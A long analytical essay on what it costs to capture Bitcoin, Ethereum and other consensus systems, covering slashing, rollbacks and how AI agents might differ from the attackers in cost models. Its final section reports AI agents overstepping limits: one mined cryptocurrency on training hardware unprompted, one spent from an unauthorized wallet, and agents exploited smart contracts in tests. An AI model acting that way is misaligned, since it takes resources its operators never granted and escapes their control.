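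Schwab also calculates the cost of rewriting six blocks for an attacker who already has 60% of the hashpower. The electricity costs $3.6 million, and the rewards for six blocks come to $1.5 million. Counting only six rewards makes the attack look more expensive than it would be, because the attacker has to produce more than six blocks to overtake the honest branch and collects the reward for every one of them.

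### Limits on how fast money can work

An attacker with $15 billion couldn't capture Bitcoin within a month, because it couldn't get enough mining machines that quickly. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would need 1.4 million, or 47% of a year's world production. Rosenthal expects them to be even harder to get. Bitmain makes about 82% of mining machines, and a large part of its output replaces worn-out ones. Rosenthal calculates that buying all of Bitmain's remaining output for 24 months would give the attacker 30% of Bitcoin's mining power. Bitmain also has close ties to the big mining pools and little reason to let a stranger buy ahead of other customers.

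An attacker could not make up the shortage by renting. Wang and colleagues found only 2 to 3 petahashes per second of Bitcoin hashpower for rent on NiceHash in May 2026, less than a hundred-thousandth of what they thought an attacker would need.

The network may also grow while the attacker is building. In Schwab's forecast, honest hashpower rises from 940 to 1,705 exahashes per second in two years, and the attacker's share drops from 34% to 22%. The 22% is probably too low, because an attacker buying enough machines to capture Bitcoin would leave fewer for other miners and so slow the network's growth. Schwab puts world production at 675 exahashes per second a year, so the attacker's purchases would leave about 870 for everyone else over the two years. Honest miners would need 765 of that to grow as forecast, which leaves very little to replace old machines.

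Electricity may take longer to obtain than machines. Wang and colleagues estimate that the attacker would need 5.2 to 6.7 gigawatts of continuous power. For comparison, Meta plans a 5-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana, and Rosenthal notes that only the first 2 gigawatts are due by 2030. Utilities usually sell this much power on long contracts, after a long wait for a connection.

On Ethereum, the attacker needs few machines but has to wait in a queue, because the software limits how many new validators can start each day. At 32 ether each, 15 million ether would fund about 470,000 validators. Coin Metrics' dates imply that Ethereum would have admitted around 2,800 of them a day for five and a half months. A mining company can sometimes pay extra to get its machines early, but an attacker can't pay to move validators up this queue. Honest validators could use the wait to notice the build-up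 and agree on a response.

Buying 15 million ether would also raise its price, which Coin Metrics' $34.39 billion figure doesn't account for. Morningstar's *Gold vs. Bitcoin* quotes Harvey's paper on a similar effect in Bitcoin, where selling 100,000 bitcoin, worth about $11.8 billion, could push the price down by 25%. An attacker on Ethereum would be buying almost three times that value in a smaller market, so the real cost would probably be well above Coin Metrics' figure.

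A build-up on this scale would be hard to hide. Wang and colleagues calculate that the mining sites would draw 65 to 84 times a US energy regulator reporting threshold, which they give as 80 megawatts. Mining chips come from a few factories, whose operators know their large customers. Even so, honest participants could notice the new sites and purchases without knowing what the buyer intended. Technology companies are building AI data centres of a similar size, and a company that buys a million mining machines might simply want to mine.

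### Could a bet against Bitcoin pay for the attack?

Harvey's most disputed claim is that the attacker could get its money back. According to Coinlive, Harvey argued that a trader could open a large enough short position with less than 10% of an average day's trading, then profit when the attack made the price collapse. Harvey also pointed out that $6 billion was only 0.26% of the value of all bitcoin.

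The short position looks too small to pay for the attack. An ordinary short position can earn at most its own value, and only if the coin becomes worthless. In the passage Morningstar quotes, Harvey puts Bitcoin's average trading volume at about $50 billion. A tenth of that is $5 billion, which wouldn't cover a $6.06 billion attack even if the price fell to zero. The attacker would have to keep selling for longer or find a larger market. If Harvey is right about the effect of an $11.8 billion sale, the attacker's own selling would also lower the price before the attack began, leaving less of a fall to profit from.

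Matt Prusak, the president of the mining company American Bitcoin, replied that gathering the machines would take years. He added that the short position would need a lot of collateral, and that exchanges could halt trading if they suspected manipulation.

Rosenthal had quantified similar objections to Farokhnia and Goharshady's paper. The paper compared the cost of the machines with the yearly trading volume in Bitcoin derivatives, which was more than a thousand times larger. Rosenthal instead used open interest, the value of the contracts outstanding at one time, because traders can buy and sell the same exposure many times in a year.

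An attacker that wanted to earn twice its costs would need a short position of about $83 billion if the attack lowered Bitcoin's price from $100,000 to $80,000. The highest open interest Rosenthal found for the previous year was about $56 billion. A deeper crash would require a smaller position, so this comparison depends heavily on the assumed 20% fall.

Rosenthal's other two objections hold for smaller positions too. With borrowed money, the attacker could open the position with collateral worth a tenth of its value. But if the price rose before the attack succeeded, the exchange would close the position and keep the collateral. Rosenthal tested such a position opened on the first day of each month in 2025, and in nine of the 12 months the exchange would have closed it before the month ended.

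Even if the attack succeeded, the exchange might not pay the attacker in full. The winnings on these contracts come from the traders on the losing side, and in a crash many of them can't cover their losses. Exchanges then shrink the winners' positions, which is called automatic deleveraging. They did this widely in October 2025, when more than $19 billion of positions were forcibly closed. An attacker with the largest winning position in the market would be an obvious candidate for this.

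Wang and colleagues modeled the whole process, assuming that the traders who normally take the other side of a bet grow suspicious as someone builds a huge short position, and pull out once they think an attack is reasonably likely. The position would grow by $15.3 billion in a week, whereas the largest weekly rise in Bitcoin's open interest between 2020 and 2025 was $5.1 billion. In 10,000 simulations, the traders typically became suspicious enough to pull out after 80 minutes, and the attacker withdrew a median of $890 million and never made a profit. The main estimate of what an attacker could withdraw is slightly higher, $1.02 billion, or 4.2% of the $24.1 billion cost.

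The simulations are weak evidence for the exact sums. Wang and colleagues set the traders' behaviour to match the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 and then tested the model partly against the same event, which they acknowledge is circular. FTX failed because it had misused its customers' money, and traders might react differently to an attack on Bitcoin itself.

The $1.02 billion may also be too low. It is Wang and colleagues' combined limit, yet it is smaller than their separate limits of $2.1 billion for regulated futures and $3.5 billion for Bitcoin funds traded on stock exchanges. One of their formulas takes the lowest limit among the markets, although an attacker could use several at once. Using the lowest limit makes little difference if the attack costs $24.1 billion. It would matter much more if Harvey's $6.06 billion were right, though $1.02 billion would still cover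 only about a sixth of that cost.

Given these replies, a bet is unlikely to cover the cost of an attack on Bitcoin in today's markets. But the objections to the bet don't raise the cost of the attack itself. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to attackers who want a profit. An attacker with another motive wouldn't need to place a bet, so exchanges couldn't stop it by freezing an account. The shortages of machines and electricity would still slow it down.

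### How the cost follows the token's price

Every figure in the table dates from a particular day. Bitcoin's cost of capture falls gradually when mining becomes less profitable, because miners switch off old machines and buy fewer new ones. Rosenthal reported that miners' revenue fell about 25% in the last three months of 2025. The number of new coins per block will halve around April 2028. Some mining companies are already converting their sites to AI, which Rosenthal expects to make an attack by an existing pool more feasible, but Schwab thinks it will strengthen the network over time.

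A falling price also reduces what an attacker can earn. Wang and colleagues estimate that a bet against Bitcoin would have recovered about 8% of the cost of an attack at the market's peak in late 2021, but only 2% after FTX collapsed a year later. By this measure, Bitcoin was safer from attackers seeking a market profit when its price was low. For attackers with other motives, a lower price only makes the attack cheaper.

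In proof of stake, the cost of an attack changes immediately with the coin's price. Suppose the validators of Marl, an invented network, have staked 200 million coins worth $50 each. An outsider who wants a third of the total stake has to buy and stake another 100 million coins, which cost $5 billion. If the price falls to 5 cents, the same coins cost $5 million, even with the same software and validators.

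Something similar happened to Terra, a proof-of-stake blockchain, in May 2022. Its validators staked a token called Luna. Terra also issued TerraUSD, a coin meant to stay at one dollar, and holders could always exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna. When TerraUSD fell below a dollar, holders rushed to exchange it. The cheaper Luna became, the more of it the software had to create for each exchange. The supply grew from hundreds of millions of tokens to trillions within days, and the price fell from around $80 at the start of the month to pennies.

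The new supply made the danger worse than in the Marl example because existing validators' stakes didn't grow with it. A newcomer could buy more Luna than all of them held for a tiny fraction of the earlier cost. On May 12, Terra's validators stopped the chain. The project announced on its official Twitter account that day that they did so to prevent governance attacks, meaning takeovers through purchased votes, after severe inflation in Luna had greatly reduced the cost of an attack. The announcement reported no attempted attacks. The validators restarted the chain within hours with a software change that blocked new stake, so that nobody could turn cheap Luna into votes.

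## Whether an attacker can be made to pay

Terra's validators stopped their chain before anyone had captured it. If an attack does succeed, its cost depends partly on what happens afterwards to the attacker's machines or coins. Coin Metrics' figure of $34.39 billion for a third of Ethereum's stake is the price of coins that the attacker would still own and could resell, unless something took them away or made them worthless. Budish and colleagues worked out when a protocol can take away an attacker's coins without hurting anyone else.

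### Losses for the attacker alone

Budish and colleagues compare what participants have invested in a system with what they can get back after an attack, ignoring anything the attacker stole or won in a bet. An attack is *cheap* if the attacker can recover its whole investment. It is *expensive due to collapse* if the attacker loses money because coins or machines have lost value for everyone. It is *expensive in the absence of collapse* (EAAC) if the attacker loses part of its investment while honest participants can recover all of theirs. A protocol has the EAAC property if every attack on it would end this way.

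With market prices held fixed, an EAAC protocol has to meet two conditions:

- For honest participants, recoverable value / invested value ≥ 1 at all times.
- For the attacker, recoverable value / invested value < 1 at some point after honest participants have seen the attack.

Suppose an attacker holds 80 million of the 200 million coins staked on Marl, the invented network whose coin trades at $50, and finalizes two conflicting histories. If the price then halves, the attacker loses $2 billion and the honest validators lose $3 billion. If the price holds and the software destroys the attacker's stake, the attacker loses $4 billion and the honest validators lose nothing, so only this second outcome meets both conditions.

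Nakamoto's argument that an attacker would ruin its own wealth depends on a collapse in value. So does the threat to change the mining algorithm after an attack, which Budish and colleagues call the "nuclear option", because the change would make the honest miners' chips worthless along with the attacker's.

The definition counts any loss as expensive, so a protocol can still qualify as EAAC if an attacker loses $4 billion of stake but makes $5 billion elsewhere. It also covers only attacks that make honest participants accept conflicting records, not those that censor payments or stop the chain.

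### If honest participants may go offline

Bitcoin keeps confirming payments no matter how many miners leave. Budish and colleagues prove that no protocol with this ability can be "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" (EAAC) against an attacker with half the resources, even if the network delivers every message on time.

The proof involves two groups, North and South, with equal resources. North is hostile and runs the protocol privately, as if South had gone offline. Because the protocol has to keep working when participants leave, North's private record is properly confirmed. South hears nothing from North, so it also carries on, and confirms payments that conflict with North's. North then publishes all its messages at once. Anyone who arrives at this point finds two complete records, and each group appears to have followed the rules while the other was silent.

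If South had been the hostile group and North the honest one, the newcomer would have received exactly the same messages, so any penalty rule must give the same result in both cases. Punishing only North penalizes the attacker in one case and honest participants in the other. Punishing both groups always harms honest participants, and punishing neither lets the attacker keep everything.

An attacker with less than half of Bitcoin's hashpower can't reliably rewrite its record, so there is nothing to punish. Once it has half, it can rewrite the record and avoid any penalty aimed at it alone. The same is true of proof-of-stake chains that follow the longest branch, so locking up coins is not enough to make targeted punishment possible.

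An earlier paper, *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2021), showed that no protocol can both keep running as participants come and go and always prove who broke the rules. It proposes keeping a full record that always grows, plus a slower one that covers only the part participants have voted to settle. Guilt can be proved for the slower record. A coffee shop could rely on the full record and risk an occasional reversal, while a car dealer could wait for the slower one. Ethereum follows the same idea by combining a growing chain with later finality.

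### If messages may be delayed without limit

Suppose instead that every honest staker is always online but the network may fail for an unknown length of time. Budish and colleagues prove that an attacker with a third of the stake can then escape punishment altogether.

This proof divides the validators into three equal groups, East, Centre and West. The connection between East and West is down, and only Centre, which is hostile, can reach both. Centre tells each that it has heard nothing from the other. East and West each see two thirds of the validators working, and the rest appear to have crashed. A protocol meant to survive that many failures has to keep going, so East and Centre confirm one history while West and Centre confirm another.

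In both histories, Centre withdraws its stake and sells it. When the connection returns, East and West can compare signatures and prove what Centre did, but Centre has no coins left to confiscate. Even a collapse in the coin's price wouldn't hurt Centre, because other people now own the coins.

An unlimited delay is a worst case, and a long split between validators would be easy to notice. But the argument also works on a network with a known maximum delay, if an attacker can withdraw and sell its stake within that time. Withdrawals therefore have to take longer than honest participants might need to discover an attack by any means, including outside the network. Budish and colleagues think this is why Ethereum's withdrawal delay is long.

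The wait can't grow forever, though. Alston, Bugge and Lehr (2025), in *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks*, point out that validators who expect to wait years to get their deposits back will treat them as an entry fee already spent. The prospect of losing the deposit then does less to keep them honest.

### What slashing needs in order to work

Budish and colleagues designed a proof-of-stake protocol that is EAAC as long as the attacker has less than two thirds of the stake. Their result assumes that honest stakers stay online and that messages arrive within a known time limit, which may be days or weeks in an emergency.

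| Honest participants | Messages | Attacker's share | What is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| May go offline | Arrive within a known time | Half | No protocol can punish the attacker alone |
| Stakers stay online | May take an unknown time | One third | The attacker can sell out before anyone sees the attack |
| Stakers stay online | Arrive within a known time, which may be long | Less than two thirds | A protocol can destroy stake worth at least a third of the total, all of it the attacker's |

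The protocol must produce proof of guilt whenever two records conflict, get that proof to all honest validators before the attacker can withdraw, and bring them to agreement on a new record without the confiscated stake.

Signed votes provide the proof, as in Casper and another protocol analysed in *Permissionless Consensus* (2023). Getting the proof to everyone in time is harder. Budish and colleagues started from Tendermint, an existing protocol with two rounds of voting on each block, and added a third round after finding that two don't guarantee prompt delivery. To agree on a new record, validators switch to a much slower procedure that waits between steps for the longest possible delay to pass.

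The limit is two thirds because confirming a block takes votes from two thirds of the stake. Unless the attacker holds that much, it needs some honest validators to vote for each block, and those validators can pass on the evidence. A protocol can raise the limit by requiring more votes for each block. If it requires 80% of the stake, it can punish attackers who hold almost 80%, but anyone with slightly more than 20% can halt it.

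Punishment is also incomplete. An attacker needs only a third of all stake to vote dishonestly and can have the rest of its validators behave perfectly. If *s* is its share of the stake, it can keep

(*s* − 1/3) / *s*

of what it had. An attacker with 40% keeps a sixth of its stake, while one with 60% keeps 44%. On Marl, 60% of the stake is worth $6 billion, so the attacker would lose about $3.3 billion and keep $2.7 billion. That is far more than the flow cost of holding the stake during an attack. For someone with an outside motive, however, it is still only a price.

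Ethereum resembles this design, and Budish and colleagues think their results support the common belief that moving to proof of stake made it more secure. They also give a reason for Ethereum to gradually drain the stake of validators who don't vote: this encourages honest stakers to stay online, as the theorem requires. But their guarantee covers the protocol they designed, which has an extra round of voting, and not Ethereum.

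### When the attackers control the penalty

A slashing penalty is a transaction that takes effect only when validators include it in a final block. In ordinary lending, a bank or court seizes the collateral of a borrower who doesn't pay. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) argues that automatic slashing has no such independent enforcer, because the validators who must carry out the penalty may be the ones who deserve it.

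Chung and Liu-Zhang prove that validators who care only about money can find out whether they have accomplices for an attack without risking anything. Joining the attack is then an equilibrium, meaning that no validator gains by staying out if the others join. This holds for any positive gain, however small compared with the stake. The result undermines a common argument for slashing, which is that a validator must risk its own stake to find accomplices. Newman relied on this risk in expecting bribes for slashable attacks to be expensive.

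So a large total stake doesn't by itself show that a network can safely protect something of similar value. The proof applies only to a coalition big enough both to finalise conflicting blocks and to keep penalties out of them. If finalising a block takes two thirds of the stake, Budish and colleagues' guarantee ends at about the same coalition size. Chung and Liu-Zhang's model, which they call idealised, leaves out punishment by people outside the protocol and any fall in the coin's price, which could cost the coalition far more than a small gain is worth.

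Evidence from real networks doesn't settle how well slashing deters attackers. Alston and colleagues found that penalties vary widely across the largest staked networks, and that some have no automatic penalties. They note that validators often break the rules because of software faults or human error, which software can't tell from malice. *The case against slashing?*, a 2024 blog post, claims that every slashing up to then had been an accident and that nobody had seen a successful attack of the kind slashing is meant to deter. Slashing may have scared attackers off, or nobody may have tried.

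Much harmful behaviour isn't slashable. Budish and colleagues focus on conflicting records partly because a validator that signs two has certainly broken the rules, whereas one that stays silent may have a bad connection. The same doubt protects a validator that leaves out a payment. The cheap bribes to displace a single Ethereum block also don't involve slashable votes. The blog post raises the question of whether attackers who feared slashing might stop the chain instead, which would hurt everyone until people agreed on a way to restart it.

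### Restoring the record automatically

After an attack, honest participants still need a single record to continue from. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) studies how far software can restore one by itself. Its procedure removes validators that provably broke the rules, then gets the rest to agree on a new starting point. For protocols designed to keep running with up to a third of the validators hostile, the paper proves that an attacker with less than five ninths of the weight can cause at most one conflict, and an attacker with less than two thirds can cause at most two.

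Suppose an attacker controls 60 of 100 equal validators and loses 33 of them after causing a conflict. It then has 27 of the remaining 67, or 40%, which is more than the third it needs to cause a second conflict. If it then loses about 22 more, a third of the remaining validators, it has 5 of 45 and can't cause another. An attacker that started with 55 validators would have 22 of 67 after the first conflict, slightly less than a third, and could not attack again.

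The repair can cancel payments even after they have become final, going back up to twice the emergency time limit. If that limit is one day, a payment isn't safe from a large attack until two days after it becomes final. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden also prove that without such a limit on delays, no procedure can both restore agreement and limit how much history it undoes.

They wanted an automatic procedure because the alternative, which researchers sometimes assume, is for an administrator to remove the attackers and restart the system. Choosing whom to remove and which payments to cancel can move a lot of money, and Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden warn that during an attack there may be nobody whose decisions all participants would accept.

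### Recovery by people

Unlike software, people can look at evidence from outside the blockchain and act even when the attacker controls every vote on the chain. Chung and Liu-Zhang suggest that this "social slashing" may be the only effective remedy once a coalition can block its own punishment.

Such efforts have had mixed results. Bitcoin Gold's developers changed its mining algorithm after the 2018 attack, but attackers returned less than two years later. Monero's community discussed checkpoints, which need a trusted publisher. The users who left Steem targeted the penalty better. Their new chain, Hive, left out Steemit's tokens, so the buyer got nothing there and other holders kept what they had. But Hive did not undo the takeover of Steem itself, and anyone who depended on the old chain had to persuade others to move.

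A coordinated fork like this comes close to EAAC by political means. It works only if exchanges, businesses and users value the new chain more than the old one, because the attacker keeps its coins on the old chain. No theorem gives the odds of that, which depend on how united the community is, how fast it can organise and whether it can agree on who the attacker was.

### Cronos, August 2026

On August 30, 2026, the validators of Cronos, a blockchain associated with the exchange Crypto.com, erased almost two hours of its history. An attacker had pushed up the price of a thinly traded token and used it as collateral to borrow $120.4 million from Tectonic, a lending service on the chain. According to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026), the Cronos team spotted the problem about 36 minutes after the attack. The validators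 halted the chain, then agreed to restart it from the last block before the attack.

The restart discarded 10,961 blocks, covering 1 hour and 54 minutes. It reversed about $111.2 million of the losses, or 92%. The other $9.19 million had already moved to other networks, where Cronos's validators couldn't reverse the transfers. Cronos said it was producing blocks again about 11 hours after the attack began.

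The rollback also cancelled every unrelated payment from those two hours. Someone who sold goods for coins during that time could have lost both the goods and the coins, as in a double-spend. A deposit from Cronos to an exchange or bridge could have vanished from the chain while the customer kept the credit. More than a week later, the team was still working with exchanges and bridges to make their records match.

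This recovery from theft was quick and mostly successful, but it is much weaker evidence about recovery from capture. The attacker had exploited a lending service and held no special power over the blockchain, so the validators were free to act against the attacker. If the attacker had controlled most of the validators, Cronos would have needed the attacker's agreement, and the other validators would have had to persuade users to abandon the official chain.

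The rollback mainly shows that Cronos's validators already had the control an attacker would be trying to buy. Molly White, who keeps a timeline of cryptocurrency failures, wrote that the chain was relatively easy to halt because it had few validators, many of them controlled by Crypto.com. The validators replaced thousands of blocks by agreeing among themselves, without buying coins or machines, whereas Qubic's campaign against Monero never replaced more than 18 at once.

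The same concern had arisen in March 2025, when Cronos's token holders voted on whether to bring back tokens the project had destroyed. Early voting went strongly against the plan. CryptoSlate's *Crypto.com influence stirs controversy in Cronos token burn reversal* reported that large validators then added 3.35 billion tokens' worth of votes in the final hours, and the proposal passed. Andre Cronje, a co-founder of the Sonic network, complained that "a single voter" had been enough to pass it. The votes came from more than one validator, so his complaint was about who controlled them.

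An estimate based on the market price of a network's stake covers only attackers who buy stake. The security company OpenZeppelin lists two other ways to gain control, compromising the software that validators run and getting enough validators to collude. If a handful of organisations run most of the validators, the cheapest attack may be to deceive, threaten or break into those organisations, and the cost of doing so has little to do with the price of the coin.

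### A power that others can use

Cronos said it had weighed the finality its users expected against the money at risk, and that restarting without the rollback would have left the attacker with the borrowed coins. That is a reasonable case for this rollback, but Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, asked what would prevent validators from reversing other transactions in the same way. The software does not distinguish a thief's payment from one that a government, a large customer or the validators themselves would like to undo, so the restraint has to come from the people involved.

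A defence against capture can easily give the buyer a grievance, as it did on Steem. Block producers there froze Steemit's tokens, an act that fits two descriptions. Their supporters saw it as preventing a capture. Justin Sun, who had bought the company, saw it as a small group taking away a buyer's property rights without any proof of wrongdoing.

A deliberate rollback would be much harder on Bitcoin or Ethereum than on Cronos, but not impossible. Daodu argues that it is practically impossible because thousands of independent miners or validators would have to cooperate. But in 2016 most of Ethereum's users accepted a change that took coins back from a thief, which led to the split that produced Ethereum Classic. Bitcoin's mining is also concentrated enough in a few pools that a small number of operators could start a rollback.

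The safeguards that make a rollback hard to abuse also make it slow to use against a real attacker. According to OpenZeppelin, networks built for speed and low cost tend to have fewer validators and more concentrated decisions, while networks that resist censorship lose some ability to act quickly. On Cronos, $9.19 million left in the time a small group took to notice and stop the chain. A community of thousands would need far longer to agree. The withdrawal delay protects only locked stake, so it doesn't stop an attacker from moving stolen coins to another network.

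A community could reduce the danger, though not remove it, by agreeing in advance on what would justify a fork, requiring a large majority, or limiting how far back a fork can go. Clear rules make pressure easier to resist because everyone can see when the people in charge break them. But an attacker can read the rules and stay just within them, for instance by censoring payments in a way that looks like poor connections.

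People can also be deceived. Budish and colleagues' proof about North and South implies that a newcomer who sees two complete records can't tell from the messages alone which side was honest. People have to choose using other evidence, such as who was online at the time, what exchanges recorded and whose public statements they trust. All of that can be forged or misreported. If the hostile side is more convincing, the community's fork will confiscate the honest validators' stake and leave the attacker in control of the version that everyone adopts.

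## How a capable AI agent differs from the attacker in the models

The cost models describe an attacker with a budget who weighs the cost of an attack against the proceeds. Most also assume, usually without discussion, that the attacker has limited time, has trouble organising accomplices and wants to avoid legal action. An AI agent is software, generally built on a language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. Some agents already control money. Several of the models' assumptions fit AI agents badly, and a few don't fit anonymous human attackers very well either.

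### Money that agents have held, lost and taken

Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, describes a typical autonomous agent as having its own blockchain wallet and being able to trade or lend coins from it without anyone approving each transaction. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, include staking coins and taking part in token-governed organisations among the strategies open to such agents. An agent can therefore hold assets that carry votes.

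The sums in the published cases are small. Marino and Juels give the figures for the first three agents in the table.

| Agent | What happened | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal of Truths | Promoted a token held in its wallet | The token's value rose to over $1 million |
| Lobstar Wilde | Sent away far more than it intended | About $450,000 |
| AIxbt | Sent ether to an attacker who had manipulated it | $100,000 |
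| Alibaba research agent | Mined cryptocurrency without instructions | Not published |
| OpenAI research model | Spent tokens from a wallet without permission | Test tokens of little real value |

Lobstar Wilde, an AI agent, meant to tip somebody $100 but accidentally sent far more. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, reports that the agent transferred its entire holding of a memecoin, a token that people buy mostly as a joke or a gamble, and values the tokens at $441,000. The agent had less to spend than that figure suggests, because the price of such a token tends to drop when someone sells a lot of it at once.

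The Alibaba case appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on training an agent to write software. Alibaba's firewall flagged unusual traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but found from the logs that the agent had started the activity itself. It had used some of the graphics chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to and its tasks didn't require it.

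In June 2026, an OpenAI model was updating a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay the fees for a test on a practice version of Ethereum. It failed to get free tokens and then used a wallet it had no permission to spend from, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

The Alibaba agent took computing power, which an attacker can use against some coins. If a coin's miners use graphics chips, an agent that diverts a company's chips gains hashpower. The flow cost is the same, but it no longer deters the attacker because the company pays it. Diverted graphics chips wouldn't help much against Bitcoin, whose miners use specialised chips.

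Nobody has publicly reported an AI agent capturing a consensus system, and none of the agents in the table came close to doing so. An agent with $1 million would have one five-thousandth of the lowest published estimate of the cost of capturing Bitcoin, but enough to briefly capture a network as small as Tarn.

The record is thin, however, and it leans towards mishaps because an agent that trades quietly and profitably doesn't make the news. Wu found that the data needed to assess this sector barely exist. Marino and Juels also point out that it may be hard to tell from a blockchain's records whether a person or a program controls an account. If an agent did rent hashpower to attack a small coin, the victims might therefore never find out that the attacker was an AI.

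### What agents could earn from software flaws

An agent that starts with little money could try to steal more. The best measurements of such theft involve smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold coins and pay them out. In a project run by the AI company Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on contracts in a simulator.

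| Contracts tested | Number | Successful attacks | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbed by real attackers between 2020 and 2025 | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
| The subset robbed after the models' training data ended | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| Recent contracts with no known flaw | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |

The first total probably overstates the models' ability, because their training data may have included descriptions of many of the attacks. The second avoids most of that problem, but two contracts account for 92% of the money. Only the third test allows a fair estimate of profit, because for the others Xiao and colleagues chose contracts they already knew were vulnerable. Running one of the agents on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

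Over the year before the study, takings on the newer contracts doubled about every 1.3 months. At that rate, $4.6 million would grow to more than $6 billion, roughly Harvey's estimate for an attack on Bitcoin, in under 14 months. But an agent can't steal more than the vulnerable contracts hold. The 207 successful attacks in the first test, which cover almost six years of real thefts, together came to less than a tenth of that $6 billion. Xiao and colleagues expect the growth to level off. Developers can also use the same agents to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

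Repairing flaws may be harder than exploiting them, though. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested later models on 541 real cases. The best system repaired 22.6% of the easy cases and 11.1% of the hard ones, while the top models' scores for exploiting flaws stayed above 25% even on hard cases. Most models scored between 31% and 38% on detecting flaws, whether a case cost five cents or $1.77 to examine, so spending more improved detection little. The main tests ran with safety filters switched off where possible, so they measure what the models can do, which may be more than an ordinary customer could get them to do. Developers have since released stronger models, so all of these scores are best read as a minimum.

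Skill at finding flaws lowers the cost of capture only where a flaw lets the agent do what would otherwise take a majority of the machines or stake. In April 2026 a bug was enough to make Litecoin replace 13 blocks. An agent that found a similar bug in another system could ignore the published prices for machines and stake until somebody fixed it. Without such a bug, the agent still needs the machines or the coins, and its programming skill doesn't make them cheaper.

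A more careful operator than Qubic would have wasted less work on Monero, but with the same share of the hashpower it would still have earned less from selfish mining than from honest mining. Researchers have used machine learning to study mining incentives, including when keeping a block secret is profitable.

### The Binance theft

Human thieves have obtained far more than any documented AI agent has. Around October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was more than four times the previous record, according to Deutscher's *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (2026). US investigators blamed the North Korean state, Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of the country's leader, rejected the accusation, according to The Korea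 Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026).

Binance said the attackers misused one of its internal AI tools. But Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, found no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack directly. The tool didn't need its own goal or money to be useful to the thieves.

The sum is slightly larger than Harvey's $6.06 billion, so at least one group of attackers has obtained roughly as much money as the published estimates of the cost of capture. It couldn't spend all of it, because two issuers of stablecoins (coins meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar) and the exchange Coinbase froze about $2.5 billion, Roberts reported, which left roughly $3.8 billion. The thieves would also have had to find someone willing to sell them more than a million mining machines. US officials say that North Korea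 uses stolen cryptocurrency to pay for weapons, so it already had another use for the money.

The thieves got the money by compromising people and company systems, without attacking consensus. That is a much better way to make money than spending $6 billion to capture Bitcoin and hoping to earn it back from double-spends or a bet on the price. This may be partly why nobody has captured the largest networks. A profit-seeking AI agent with similar skills would have the same choice, so the cost of a majority would be a poor measure of its victims' risk.

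Exchanges that hold customers' coins can also vote with them, as three exchanges did on Steem. An intruder who controlled an exchange's accounts could gain the same influence without buying any tokens.

### Attention, patience and accomplices

A person would hardly search 2,849 contracts for a profit of $218, but the agents in Xiao and colleagues' test could, because each search cost an average of $1.22. Some small systems have been safe mainly because attacking them wasn't worth a person's time. The 2019 double-spends that took only $10 and $30 looked odd because the attacker was presumably a person who could have spent the time on something else. If software can do the whole job for less than those amounts, the smallest coins and treasuries become worth checking.

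Patience matters in several of the models. In the model by Badertscher and colleagues, an attacker with a longer horizon profits more from buying machines than from renting them. The fee-raising attacks that Gans and Halaburda describe would suit an attacker that can watch the queue of payments day and night.

Waiting still costs money. Machines wear out, borrowed coins accrue interest, and the agent has to pay for the computing it runs on. Ethereum's queue for new validators would delay a patient agent as long as it delays anyone else.

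A long operation also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Lobstar Wilde gave away everything it had of one token because it misunderstood a single request. One agent built by one developer is weak evidence about the best systems, but the case shows how much a single mistake can lose. A bank can often reverse a mistaken transfer, but an agent that sent the money for an attack to the wrong address would have to rely on the recipient to return it.

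Agents could also make it easier to recruit accomplices. Newman's calculations give the price at which a small miner should accept a bribe, but leave out the work of finding miners and persuading them. An agent could hold thousands of conversations at once. The model already treats the $720,000 bribe on Tarn as the whole cost, so an agent wouldn't lower that figure but would make it more realistic, especially for a network with thousands of small miners instead of 100.

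Marino and Juels add that smart contracts can make payments automatically, so people may work for an agent without trusting it or even knowing that it is an AI. This would help with bribery attacks, which are weak because nobody has to believe an anonymous stranger's promise. But a contract can guarantee only the money already in it. Newman's attacker on Bitcoin might have to promise up to $60 billion, and automatic payment wouldn't make that promise believable from an agent with $1 million.

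Agents could also be offered bribes. Suppose copies of the same agent run machines for the 60 Tarn miners whom the attacker needs. If each copy considers only its own effect on the outcome, it accepts slightly more than $12,000, as the human miners did. If the copies reason that they will all make the same choice, they count the full loss of their owners' machines, and the attacker has to pay more than $60 million. But a message that deceives one copy may deceive all 60, in which case the attacker pays nothing.

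Some people might refuse a profitable bribe. Whether an agent would refuse one would depend on how its developers trained it and what its operator told it to do, so the models' assumption that everyone accepts could be more or less accurate for agents than for people.

### When losing money does not deter

A high cost of capture stops any agent that can't raise the money, whatever its goals, because it can't rent the machines. If an agent can raise the money, the cost will deter it only if the agent values money or will need it later.

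One way to write this is to let *L* be the sum the agent would forfeit, *p* the chance that it really loses that sum, and *g* how far the capture would advance its goal. Let *m* be how far losing one dollar would set the goal back, in the same units as *g*. The loss deters the agent if

*p* × *m* × *L* > *g*

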